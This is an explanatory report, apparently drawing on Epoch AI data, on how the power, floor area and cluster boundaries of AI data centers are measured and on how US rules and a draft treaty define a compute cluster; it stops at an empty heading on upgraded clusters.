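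The PUE of 1.10 is probably too low for this formula, because it is an annual average and the formula is for peak demand. Pilz and colleagues derived it from a US government report, in which specialised AI data centers had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below the national average. They subtracted the same 0.29 from the national averages for other years, which gave 1.10 for 2025.

Epoch AI's current method gives a higher total. It starts from the power of a whole server and adds 14 percent for other hardware. With Pilz and Heim's figure of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, 100,000 chips need about 145 MW of IT power, about 2 percent more than the 142 MW above. Facility power is then 174 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2, or 203 MW with 1.4. The two methods' totals for the whole site differ by up to 30 percent.

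The server overhead is uncertain too. Pilz and colleagues took their figure of 2.03 from one Nvidia server, the DGX H100, and applied it to every type of chip, a limitation they acknowledge. For servers with other companies' chips, Epoch AI uses 1.74, based on a newer Nvidia design.

Figures from owners are not necessarily better. Pilz and colleagues used them for 15 percent of their systems and found that some covered only the hardware, while others included cooling and conversion losses. Some of the figures came from the Top500, which ranks supercomputers and lists their average power during a test. Pilz and colleagues multiplied these by 1.5 to estimate peak power. The reported and calculated values had a correlation of 0.97, but this does not show what the owners measured, because the correlation would be just as high if every owner had left out the same share for cooling.

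The formula can also expose mistakes in chip counts. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI campus in Abilene moves to phase two* puts the capacity of each Abilene building at up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 systems", each of which contains 72 GPUs. With 103 MW of IT power per building, that would leave about 29 watts per GPU, which is far too little. Epoch AI notes that phrases like this usually mean 50,000 GPUs, which would leave a plausible 2 kW for each GPU and its share of the other hardware.

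### Estimates from satellite images and permits

The number of chips is not public for most sites, so Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment. Its model uses the type of equipment and features such as the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat a site can remove. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, because power supplies and lighting also produce heat. Epoch AI therefore divides cooling capacity by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power, then multiplies IT power by the peak PUE to get facility power.

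At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. But the method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

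Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For data centers not run by hyperscalers, it also usually takes facility power to be 1.4 times IT power. Mistaking one measure for the other can therefore cause as large an error as estimating a site's power from its fans.

Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. At that value, eight buildings would total 1,176 MW, within a range of 1,112 to 1,520 MW. Dividing 147 MW by the 103 MW of IT power per building gives a peak PUE of about 1.43.

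In late 2026 Epoch AI put the total for the 96 AI data centers in its directory at 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. The 4.5 GW difference is more than the facility power of three Abilene campuses. Average use would be about 12 to 16 GW if the 60 to 80 percent range applies to facility power.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data, listed 76 of the 96 sites as operating and 20 as under construction in November 2026. If all 15.1 GW is at the operating sites, they average about 199 MW of IT power each, compared with 157 MW when dividing by all 96.

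### "Gigawatt" announcements

Announcements about Abilene have used facility power for the whole campus and IT power for its parts. When Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running, *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus id Officially Live* (Oladimeji, 2025) described a "planned 1.2GW site" whose first two buildings supported "200MW+ of IT". The 1.2 GW fits Epoch AI's estimate of facility power, and Epoch AI gives all eight buildings the same IT power. A reader who subtracts 200 MW from 1.2 GW will wrongly conclude that the remaining six buildings have about 167 MW each, compared with 100 MW for each of the first two.

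Oracle's figures caused similar difficulties in 2026. In April it wrote that 200 MW was operational at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Changelog* converts this to about 300 MW of facility power and records a delay to the site's timeline as a result. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* had earlier put the operating capacity at 0.6 GW. In September an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity", had been delivered to the customer. The 75 percent is correct because 618 MW is IT power and the site's total IT power is 824 MW. As a share of the advertised 1.2 GW, 618 MW would be only 52 percent.

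Elon Musk's announcement of Colossus 2 confused planned and operating capacity. On 17 January 2026, in a post reproduced by 3DTested, he wrote that it was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite images suggested that the site had only 350 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power that month at 239 MW, or about 335 MW of facility power with a peak PUE of 1.4.

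SpaceX's prospectus uses another measure, describing the first group of machines at Colossus 2 as having "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers alone, and the other hardware brings the total to 239 MW. By June 2026 the site had 946 MW of IT power and, with either of Epoch AI's usual values for peak PUE, more than 1.1 GW of facility power. Musk's description had therefore become accurate for facility power about five months after he gave it.

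In May 2026, Cleanview counted about 1.3 GW of turbines at Southaven and a permit for roughly 1.2 GW of permanent generators, none of which xAI had installed. In September, the headline of *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a 1.2 GW power plant under construction. Adding 1.2 GW to 1.3 GW could overstate the site's supply, because the permanent generators may replace some of the turbines.

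Plans are much larger than anything in operation. Epoch AI found that Stargate's seven US sites had more than 9 GW of planned capacity in April 2026, when only Abilene was running. The corrected operating capacity of 0.3 GW was about 3 percent of that total. The planned figures measure facility power. Epoch AI lists the site in Shackelford County, Texas, at 2.0 GW of facility power, while its directory entry for the site projects 1.4 GW of IT power.

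Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports a plan for "10 gigawatts of compute" in 2027 alone. If this is facility power with a peak PUE of 1.4, the hardware would get about 7.1 GW, nearly 3 GW less than if the figure is IT power. That difference is more than three times the IT power of the whole Abilene campus.

The number of gigawatt data centers depends on whether the count uses IT power or facility power. In Epoch AI's late 2026 figures, only Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more than 1 GW of IT power, although Colossus 2 and Abilene both have more computing performance than it does. All three reach 1 GW of facility power, the measure Epoch AI uses for its "1 GW threshold".

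### Floor area

Published areas for a site can differ even more than its megawatt figures. R&D World describes Abilene as an 875-acre site (about 38 million square feet). TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gives 4 million square feet for the finished campus. That figure must refer to the buildings, because the first two total 980,000 square feet. The land area is more than nine times the floor space.

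EU law requires data center operators to report two kinds of floor area. The European Commission's regulation defines "total floor area" as the area of every floor of a data center's buildings, and "computer room floor area" as only the space for computing, storage and telecommunication equipment. For a group of buildings, the operator adds up their areas. Neither figure includes the surrounding land, where much of the cooling and power equipment of a large AI data center stands.

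Floor area is also a poor guide to power. Some definitions of "hyperscale" include both a minimum of 10,000 square feet and a figure of 100 MW. Abilene has about 206 watts of IT power per square foot of building. At that density, 10,000 square feet would hold only about 2 MW of hardware, and 100 MW would need about 485,000 square feet, almost exactly the size of one Abilene building.

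## Compute cluster: machines joined by a fast network

Whether the computers at a site can work together on one task depends on the network between them, which megawatts and floor area don't measure. *Etude de la Distribution de Calculs Creux sur une Grappe Multi-coeurs* (2019), a work on scientific computing, defines a cluster as two or more computers on a local network, often a fast one, that work together as a single parallel computer. This is too vague for a law meant to cover only the largest clusters, because almost any two computers can exchange data at some speed. US officials and legislators therefore added a minimum network speed. The same machines can count as one cluster or two, depending on the minimum speed and the definition's wording.

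### Why training needs a fast network

Chips that train a model together can divide the work in two main ways, which *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of very large chips, describes as data parallelism and model parallelism. In data parallelism, each chip or small group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Each copy produces adjustments to the parameters, and the chips have to combine these before they continue so that the copies stay identical. In model parallelism, each chip holds only part of the model, so the chips have to pass intermediate results to one another for every example.

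As a simplified example of how a slow link delays computing, suppose a model has 100 billion parameters. After every five seconds of computing, each server has to send one 16-bit number per parameter, or 1,600 gigabits.

| Network speed per server | Time to send | Share of time the chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 16 seconds | 76% |
| 300 Gbit/s | 5.3 seconds | 52% |
| 2,800 Gbit/s (xAI's figure for Colossus 1) | 0.6 seconds | 10% |

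Real systems send some results while they compute others, which shortens the wait. But the exchange happens at every step of training, which may last for months, so the network still largely determines how much of the chips' speed a training run can use.

*Wafer-scale Computing* used a theoretical model of 16,384 H100 chips training GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Raising the speed of the links within each group of chips from 900 gigabytes to 2 terabytes per second cut the calculated training time by 36.9 percent, with no change to the chips' own speed.

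*H2* (2025), a study of training on several types of chip, measured how fast a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 256 chips of one type at a time. The type with the highest theoretical speed processed only 99.5 tokens (pieces of text) per chip per second, compared with 136.9 and 143.7 for two of the others. The paper attributes this to both limited memory and slow communication, so the result doesn't show how much was due to the network alone.

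### Links inside a server and links between racks

Chips in the same server can exchange data much faster than chips in different servers. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 900 gigabytes per second (7,200 Gbit/s) per chip for NVLink, the connection between chips in a server. At xAI's Colossus 1, the network between servers provides 2,800 Gbit/s for eight chips, or 350 Gbit/s per chip, about a twentieth as much. If Nvidia's figure counts traffic in both directions and xAI's counts only one, the difference is closer to a factor of ten.

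A cluster may also have more than one network between its servers. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes two clusters at Meta in which each server has eight Nvidia A100 chips. A "front-end" network carries control traffic, and a "back-end" network carries the adjustments that the chips exchange during training. The software uses the faster links inside a server where it can.

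The boundary between the inside and outside of a machine is less clear in newer hardware. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with NVLink, so the fast links extend across a whole rack. The 32 AI chips in Tenstorrent's Galaxy machine communicate over Ethernet, the standard technology for links between computers. The same wiring can continue from one machine to the next, according to *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026). A legal definition that counts only the network between "machines" therefore needs to specify whether a machine is a chip, a server or a rack.

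### Three US definitions

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies and others to report any "potential large-scale computing cluster" that they acquired, developed or possessed. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set a definition to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". The cluster also needed a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

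The order used the same definition in a planned rule requiring cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers. The provisional test covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained on such a cluster. A cluster running at a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity". The proposal dropped the earlier wording about a single data center and raised the network speed threshold, without explaining either change. It defined a "large-scale computing cluster" as a cluster that meets the thresholds,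 so only the thresholds determine what counts.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, used most of the order's wording but set no condition on the machines' location. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, defines a cluster as machines that are joined by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, can together perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and can be used to train AI.

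| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Single data center | No condition | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum, in operations per second | 10²⁰ | More than 10²⁰, without sparsity | At least 10²⁰ |
| Fate | Revoked in January 2025 | Not finalised | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the Commerce threshold as higher than the order's because it specifies a faster network. But the proposal is broader in one respect, since it could cover a cluster spread across several data centers.

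None of the three definitions is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). The Commerce proposal, which was meant to carry out Executive Order 14110, had not been finalised as of November 2024, the date of the copy behind AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A later order told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, which would include the Commerce proposal (Federal Register, 2025).

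### "Transitively connected" and the two-hall example

"Transitively connected" means connected through a chain of links. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between them. The word "transitively" is necessary because servers in a large cluster usually connect to switches rather than directly to one another.

To apply the definition, one can map the network and erase every link that is no faster than the threshold. Any machines that still have a path between them form one cluster. One then adds up their theoretical speeds.

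A data center might have two halls, each with the equivalent of 30,000 H100s and a fast internal network, joined only by a 200 Gbit/s connection. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, so each hall would have a theoretical maximum of about 0.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

| | Does the 200 Gbit/s link count? | Result | Above the threshold? |
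|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes | One cluster of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| SB 1047 | Yes | One cluster of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Commerce proposal | No | Two clusters of about 0.6 × 10²⁰ | No |

The result depends on how operations are counted. On 16-bit numbers, for example, even the two halls together would be below the threshold.

An owner could remove the halls from the order's scope by slowing the link to 100 Gbit/s. This would make it harder to train one model across both halls, but would have little effect if each hall ran its own work. The owner would not have to change anything to stay outside the scope of the Commerce proposal.

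The opposite problem is that two halls can count as one cluster even if they are of little use as a single machine. The definitions require a fast link but don't require it to have enough capacity for all the machines that share it. Two halls joined by one 400 Gbit/s link would be one cluster under all three definitions. But if all 30,000 chips in one hall sent data to the other at once, each would get about 13 Mbit/s, less than many home internet connections provide.

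They also don't specify which network counts. Two groups of servers might share a front-end network of more than 100 Gbit/s but have separate back-end networks, so that they can't exchange training results quickly. The order, read literally, would treat them as one cluster. None of the definitions mentions latency, the delay before data arrive, although it also affects how well machines work together.

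### Speed per link, per machine or in total

"Networking of over 300 Gbit/s" could refer to the speed of each link, of all the links from one machine, or of the whole network. The difference can decide whether a very large installation counts at all. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers with eight H100s each, and every server has eight network links of 200 Gbit/s. The Commerce proposal could then apply in three ways:

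| What the speed refers to | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each link | 200 Gbit/s | 10,000 separate servers, none near the threshold |
| Each server | 1,600 Gbit/s | One cluster of about 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| All servers together | 16 million Gbit/s | One cluster of about 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

Commerce probably did not mean the total for all servers, because that would make the speed test almost meaningless. For example, 301 servers with links of just 1 Gbit/s each would pass.

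Arguably, the most natural reading is that the threshold applies to the speed of each link. Engineers name networks by link speed, as in "Gigabit Ethernet", and data center links commonly run at 100, 200 or 400 Gbit/s. A threshold of "over 100" includes links of 200 Gbit/s, while "over 300" excludes them but includes links of 400 Gbit/s. But the number of links doesn't matter under this reading. In the two-hall example, a hundred parallel links of 200 Gbit/s would connect the halls at a combined 20,000 Gbit/s, and the halls would still be two clusters under the Commerce proposal.

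The network speed of each machine is closer to what matters for training, but it depends on what counts as a machine. Each chip in Tenstorrent's Galaxy has eight or ten connected ports of 400 Gbit/s, which gives 3,200 or 4,000 Gbit/s per chip and 112,000 Gbit/s for all the ports in the machine. Many of those ports connect chips within the Galaxy, so the last figure is a poor measure of its connection to other machines.

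The choice makes less difference at Colossus 1, where the network provides 2,800 Gbit/s per server and an average of 350 Gbit/s per chip, both above 300 Gbit/s. Epoch AI estimates the cluster's computing performance at 5.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than five times the computing threshold.

Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA (2024)) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA (2024)), asked Commerce for clearer rules and consistent methods for measuring computing, but neither asked how to measure network speed.

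The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, came closer. MIRI (2024) recommended that companies report the number and types of chips in each cluster and the specifications of the connections between them. Officials could then calculate the speed per link or per machine. However, Commerce planned to send detailed questions only to companies that had first notified it of a cluster above the thresholds or a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with no such training run would not receive the questions if it measured speed per link and concluded that it had no such cluster.

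### Clusters with many customers

A cloud provider may divide one cluster among many customers. The three US definitions depend on what the machines could do together, not on who uses them, so the most straightforward reading is that a shared cluster still counts as one. Commerce evidently expected to cover such clusters, because its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024), says the requirement is for leading AI developers and cloud providers.

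If each customer's share were counted separately, reportable clusters could appear or disappear without any change to the hardware. Suppose ten customers each rent 10,000 H100s in a cluster of 100,000. Each share can perform about 0.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, far below the threshold. If one customer then rented slightly more than half of the chips, that share would be a reportable cluster. On research clusters such as Meta's, users submit jobs to scheduling software, and a single job can use hundreds of servers, so how the machines are divided may change from one job to the next.

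The argument for counting each customer's share separately is that the total overstates the computing power any one customer can use. This argument is strongest where the provider has configured the network so that different customers' servers can't communicate. Cables still join the servers, but it is unclear whether they are "connected" in the legal sense. The provider could usually reverse this configuration in software, which is a reason to count the whole cluster anyway.

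Under SB 1047, the size of the whole cluster would have determined whether its operator was covered. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the resources under that customer's control. A provider with thousands of small customers would therefore have operated a "computing cluster" but had few of these checks to make.

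### A much lower line in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later proposed a definition that covers far smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit large AI training runs and allow a "covered chip cluster" only in monitored facilities. A covered cluster is one with more computing capacity or more chip memory than 16 H100s. The paper describes its numerical limits as best guesses that need further study.

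Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to perform work together.

Measured in 8-bit operations, as in the two-hall example, the US threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 50,500 H100s, or about 3,200 times the treaty's limit. The US order and the Commerce proposal required companies to report their clusters, while the treaty is meant to make secret training impractical.

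The authors chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, and 16 H100s because very few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to notes on the treaty's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, an unmonitored cluster of that size, running at half its maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, would need 7.3 days for 10²² operations, the level above which the treaty requires monitoring. It would need two years for 10²⁴, the level above which the treaty prohibits training. A lower limit on chips would restrict training further but be harder to enforce. According to the notes, clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find and those below 100 would be quite difficult.

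Unlike the US definitions, the draft does not require a fast network. One of its examples is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. Those 24 chips are enough even if the servers are not connected, so three tenants of a colocation data center could form a covered cluster without knowing of one another. Two such servers would not be covered, because they have 16 chips and the draft requires "greater than 16".

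The memory test is meant to prevent people from training a model across several clusters that are each below the computing limit. It also covers some slower hardware. One type of chip in the *H2* study is slower than Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, but has 96 gigabytes of memory. A server with 16 of them has 1,536 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s, so the server would count as a covered cluster on its own. *Article II*, the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, has no memory test and would not cover the server.

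The draft is more specific about network speed than the US texts because it adds up the bandwidth between servers. But it doesn't make clear whether the sum is for each pair of servers or for the whole network. The comparison with home internet connections suggests the authors meant individual connections. If the sum is for the whole network, 30 people with one H100 and a 1 Gbit/s internet connection each might exceed the limit without working together.

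The opening words, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", cause a larger problem. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" could mean any 17 H100s in the world, connected or not. The three conditions for a networked cluster would then serve no purpose, so the intended meaning is almost certainly narrower.

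## One cluster or several: across sites and over time

Fast links can join machines in different buildings, campuses or states, and owners keep adding and replacing chips. Anyone counting clusters therefore has to decide which machines to count together and when an upgraded cluster becomes a new one. Pilz and colleagues had to make both decisions in 2025 for their dataset of AI supercomputers.

### Four possible boundaries

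A single system could be limited to one building, one campus, or a fixed distance such as 2 or 5 miles, or it could have no distance limit as long as it can train large models. The table shows how many systems each of these four options yields in three cases. The third is a pair of Microsoft data centers in different states.

| Boundary | Stargate Abilene | Colossus 1 and 2 (June 2026) | Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin and Atlanta |
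|---|---|---|---|
| One building | 8 | 3 | At least 2 |
| One campus | 1 | 2 or more | 2 |
| Within 2 or 5 miles | 1 | Depends on the limit | 2 |
| Able to train large models together | 1 if well connected | Depends on the link | 1 if the link is fast enough |

Pilz and colleagues chose the campus as the unit, rather than the single building, because a building boundary would separate well-connected chips in neighbouring buildings. This would happen at Abilene if one network joins all eight buildings. This is a good reason, but a campus boundary can cause the same problem on a larger scale. For example, it would split the Colossus 2 training cluster if the data centers in Memphis and Southaven are not on one continuous site.

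They rejected a fixed distance because they did not know the precise location of most systems. That reason is weaker now, because Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gives a location for 406 of 482 records, although some may be less exact than a street address. Its newer directory of AI data centers has an address for 82 of 96 sites. But any distance limit would still be arbitrary. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles from each other, and another about 50 miles away. A 5-mile limit would separate all four, while a 20-mile limit would group three of them.

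They objected to the last option because it requires data on network architecture and on the connections between systems, which public reports almost never provide. But their own definition refers to high-bandwidth networks within the campus, which they usually couldn't check either. They included systems with inadequate networks because an owner can upgrade the network for about 10 to 20 percent of the system's total cost.

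This argument would also justify counting two linkable campuses as one cluster. If a network that an owner could easily add counts as present, so should a link between two campuses, which can cost even less relative to the sites it joins. The better reason for choosing the campus as the unit is that outsiders can see it.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) later separated the two ideas. A "GPU cluster" must have suitable chips on a continuous campus, and only those with high-bandwidth links between the chips count as "AI supercomputers". Epoch AI also renamed the dataset from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters".

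Pilz and colleagues marked 20 entries as unclear because the system might span several campuses, and 8 as probably not a single cluster. Together these are about 3 percent of the 825 entries. Elsewhere in the paper, they report excluding 36 entries for the same two reasons, and they do not explain the difference.

Both figures probably understate the uncertainty. An entry counts as a single cluster if the source clearly implies one and nothing contradicts it, but sources seldom describe a site's boundaries or network. Some Chinese computing zones, for example, publish only a combined total for several campuses. Pilz and colleagues left out about 30,000 Nvidia H20 chips that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek probably owns, because they were not sure the chips were all in one place.

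### How distant sites can train one model

In ordinary data parallelism, the sites have to combine their adjustments after every training step. Companies can do this over long distances if the links are fast enough. Otherwise, they can change the training method so that the sites communicate less.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run for a model with 72 trillion parameters, spread across 23 data centers in the eastern United States. The sites have 10 GW of power in total and are joined by 4,800 km of fast fibre links. Each training step takes about five seconds of computing, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second to exchange data between sites.

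- Light in fibre needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the signal's journey takes only 24 milliseconds.
- Sending the adjustments takes most of the remaining time and requires 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighbouring sites.
- The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion for building the data centers.

In theory, the exchange would add at most five days to a 100-day training run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and engineering work, and require permits in several states.

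The best-known method for slower links is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", from researchers at Google DeepMind. Each site starts with the same parameters and trains alone for a number of steps. The sites then calculate how far each copy has moved and combine the results:

Combined change = average across sites of (shared starting parameters − the site's parameters after training alone)

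A second optimisation step uses this average to update the shared model, and the sites continue training from there. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments ran up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the total data sent by a factor of 500.

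Google's latest version also removes the need for sites to wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each group of chips sends pieces of its model to a central program while it continues to compute. The program combines the pieces as soon as enough groups have reported, and a group that has failed or fallen behind catches up later. The paper simulates the bandwidth that eight data centers would need to train a model with 5 billion parameters if their chips are to spend 95 percent of the time computing:

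| Method | One-second steps | Five-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 198 Gbit/s | 40 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit numbers | 3.3 Gbit/s | 0.68 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers | 0.84 Gbit/s | 0.17 Gbit/s |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares 198 Gbit/s with 0.84 Gbit/s. Sending 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers accounts for about a factor of four of the difference.

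Google also tested the method on real machines, training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data center, whereas ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company would reserve more bandwidth for a large training run. In separate quality tests, models trained with the new method scored 64.1 percent on average, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training.

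These links are far slower than the minimum speeds in the US legal definitions of a cluster, so sites could train a model together and still count as separate clusters. But 12 billion parameters is small for a model in 2026, and the method may work less well with more sites. Epoch AI cites a finding that using eight sites instead of one with the original DiLoCo has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute in total as a single site to get the same result.

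Volunteers and small companies have trained models over the ordinary internet, but by the end of 2025 their largest runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest at leading companies. Epoch AI found that these projects were growing about 20-fold a year, but did not expect them to catch up this decade.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. In this stage of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training machines adjust the model to favour the better ones. The machines that produce the attempts need only an occasional new copy of the model. For Prime Intellect's model INTELLECT-2, these machines were in different places, connected over the internet, and used four times as much compute as the training machines. A definition based on joint training has to specify whether the machines that produce the attempts belong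 to the cluster.

### Google's training runs and Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Google has trained leading models across data centers since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on TPUs in several data centers. Google grouped the chips into "SuperPods", large blocks with their own fast network. Training used model parallelism within each SuperPod and data parallelism between them. The links between data centers were fast enough to keep all copies of the model synchronised at every training step.

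*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes similar training on multiple pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in several data centers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the "goodput" of this run, roughly the share of time that went into useful training, at 93 percent. The first Gemini models, trained at a smaller scale, reached 97 percent. The difference does not measure how much the distance between data centers lowers goodput, because both generations used several data centers and hardware failures also lower it.

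The number of clusters that trained these models depends on how a cluster is defined. A functional definition, based on what the machines can do together, gives one cluster per training run. Google calls part of the network it used for Gemini Ultra "inter-cluster", which suggests several clusters. The campus definition gives no clear answer because Google has not published enough about the locations. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it is unclear how many sites were used for the first Gemini model or how far apart they were. Epoch AI describes the data centers for Gemini 2.5 as nearby buildings, which could mean a single campus. Pilz and colleagues list Google DeepMind among the developers that have trained models across campuses.

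The locations of Microsoft's sites are public, but it is uncertain whether the company uses them jointly. In November 2025 it announced that it was connecting its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away, as an "AI superfactory". Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre that would later include more sites. A Microsoft manager called this a "virtual supercomputer" and said that a network of sites would support a single job.

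Light would cover 700 miles of fibre in about 6 milliseconds, far less than the several seconds a training step takes. The bandwidth matters more, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't give it, and it can't be worked out from the total length of fibre. The announcement says the Atlanta site had been running since October but gives no opening date for the Wisconsin site.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a companion article, describes a looser arrangement in which the network pools the sites for many kinds of AI work and keeps as many GPUs as possible busy. Sending separate jobs to different sites takes much less bandwidth than training one model across them. Microsoft has clearly designed Fairwater for joint training, but neither article names a model trained across both sites, so they are not evidence that joint training has happened.

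Epoch AI lists Fairwater Atlanta as a separate data center, with 769,000 H100-equivalents. The largest site, Colossus 2, has 1,112,000. A functional definition could count Fairwater Atlanta and the Fairwater site in Wisconsin as one cluster, which would be larger than Colossus 2 if the Wisconsin site has more than about 343,000 H100-equivalents.

### Choosing between a site and a working system

The main advantage of a site-based definition is that outsiders can check it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the cooling equipment of a large AI data center is hard to hide. Satellite images make the edges of a campus fairly clear, even without exact property lines, and officials could compare a company's report with images and permits. Buried fibre between sites is much harder to see, and its capacity can't be judged from above.

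Counting by site also assigns each chip to one location, so totals don't include any chip twice. Under a functional definition, the chips in Atlanta could belong to a local cluster one week and a multi-state cluster the next.

But a site-based definition can miss computing power that is spread across several sites. Suppose a law applies to clusters of more than 100,000 H100s, and a company has four campuses with 60,000 each, joined by fast fibre. No campus exceeds the threshold, but the company can train a model on all 240,000 chips. It may have spread out because no single place had enough electricity, not to avoid the law. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several linked sites once they need more than 10 GW. If so, site-based definitions will work worst for the largest training runs.

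The four campuses would still be easy to find. Without any network data, a regulator could set a lower threshold for each site and add up the computing power of all the sites a company owns or rents. The total would include chips with no fast link between them, so it would measure the company's overall computing power rather than the size of a cluster.

Training spread across many small sites is a harder problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that new training methods could challenge key assumptions behind the regulation of computing, but says export controls are still relevant. These controls apply to chips, so they don't depend on where one cluster ends and another begins.

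A functional definition would cover the four campuses directly, and a regulator could demand the network data that the public lacks. But it is hard to decide what "able to train large models together" should mean. Google's test suggests that almost any two AI data centers could train a 12-billion-parameter model together over ordinary links. Without a minimum model size and training speed, the definition could count most of the world's AI data centers as one cluster.

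A regulator could instead count only the sites that a company has used together. That would avoid counting hypothetical clusters, but each cluster would exist only for the length of a training run, and the regulator might learn of it only afterwards. The cluster could also change during a run. Google has experimented with adding spare chips partway through training, in some cases raising the compute to four times the original level for half of the steps.

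It seems better to keep the site as the unit and record the links between sites separately. Pilz and colleagues say they would need to know the bandwidth between AI supercomputers to judge which are suitable for joint training. An analyst who had that figure for each pair of sites could apply either definition to the same data.

### When an upgraded cluster counts as a new one

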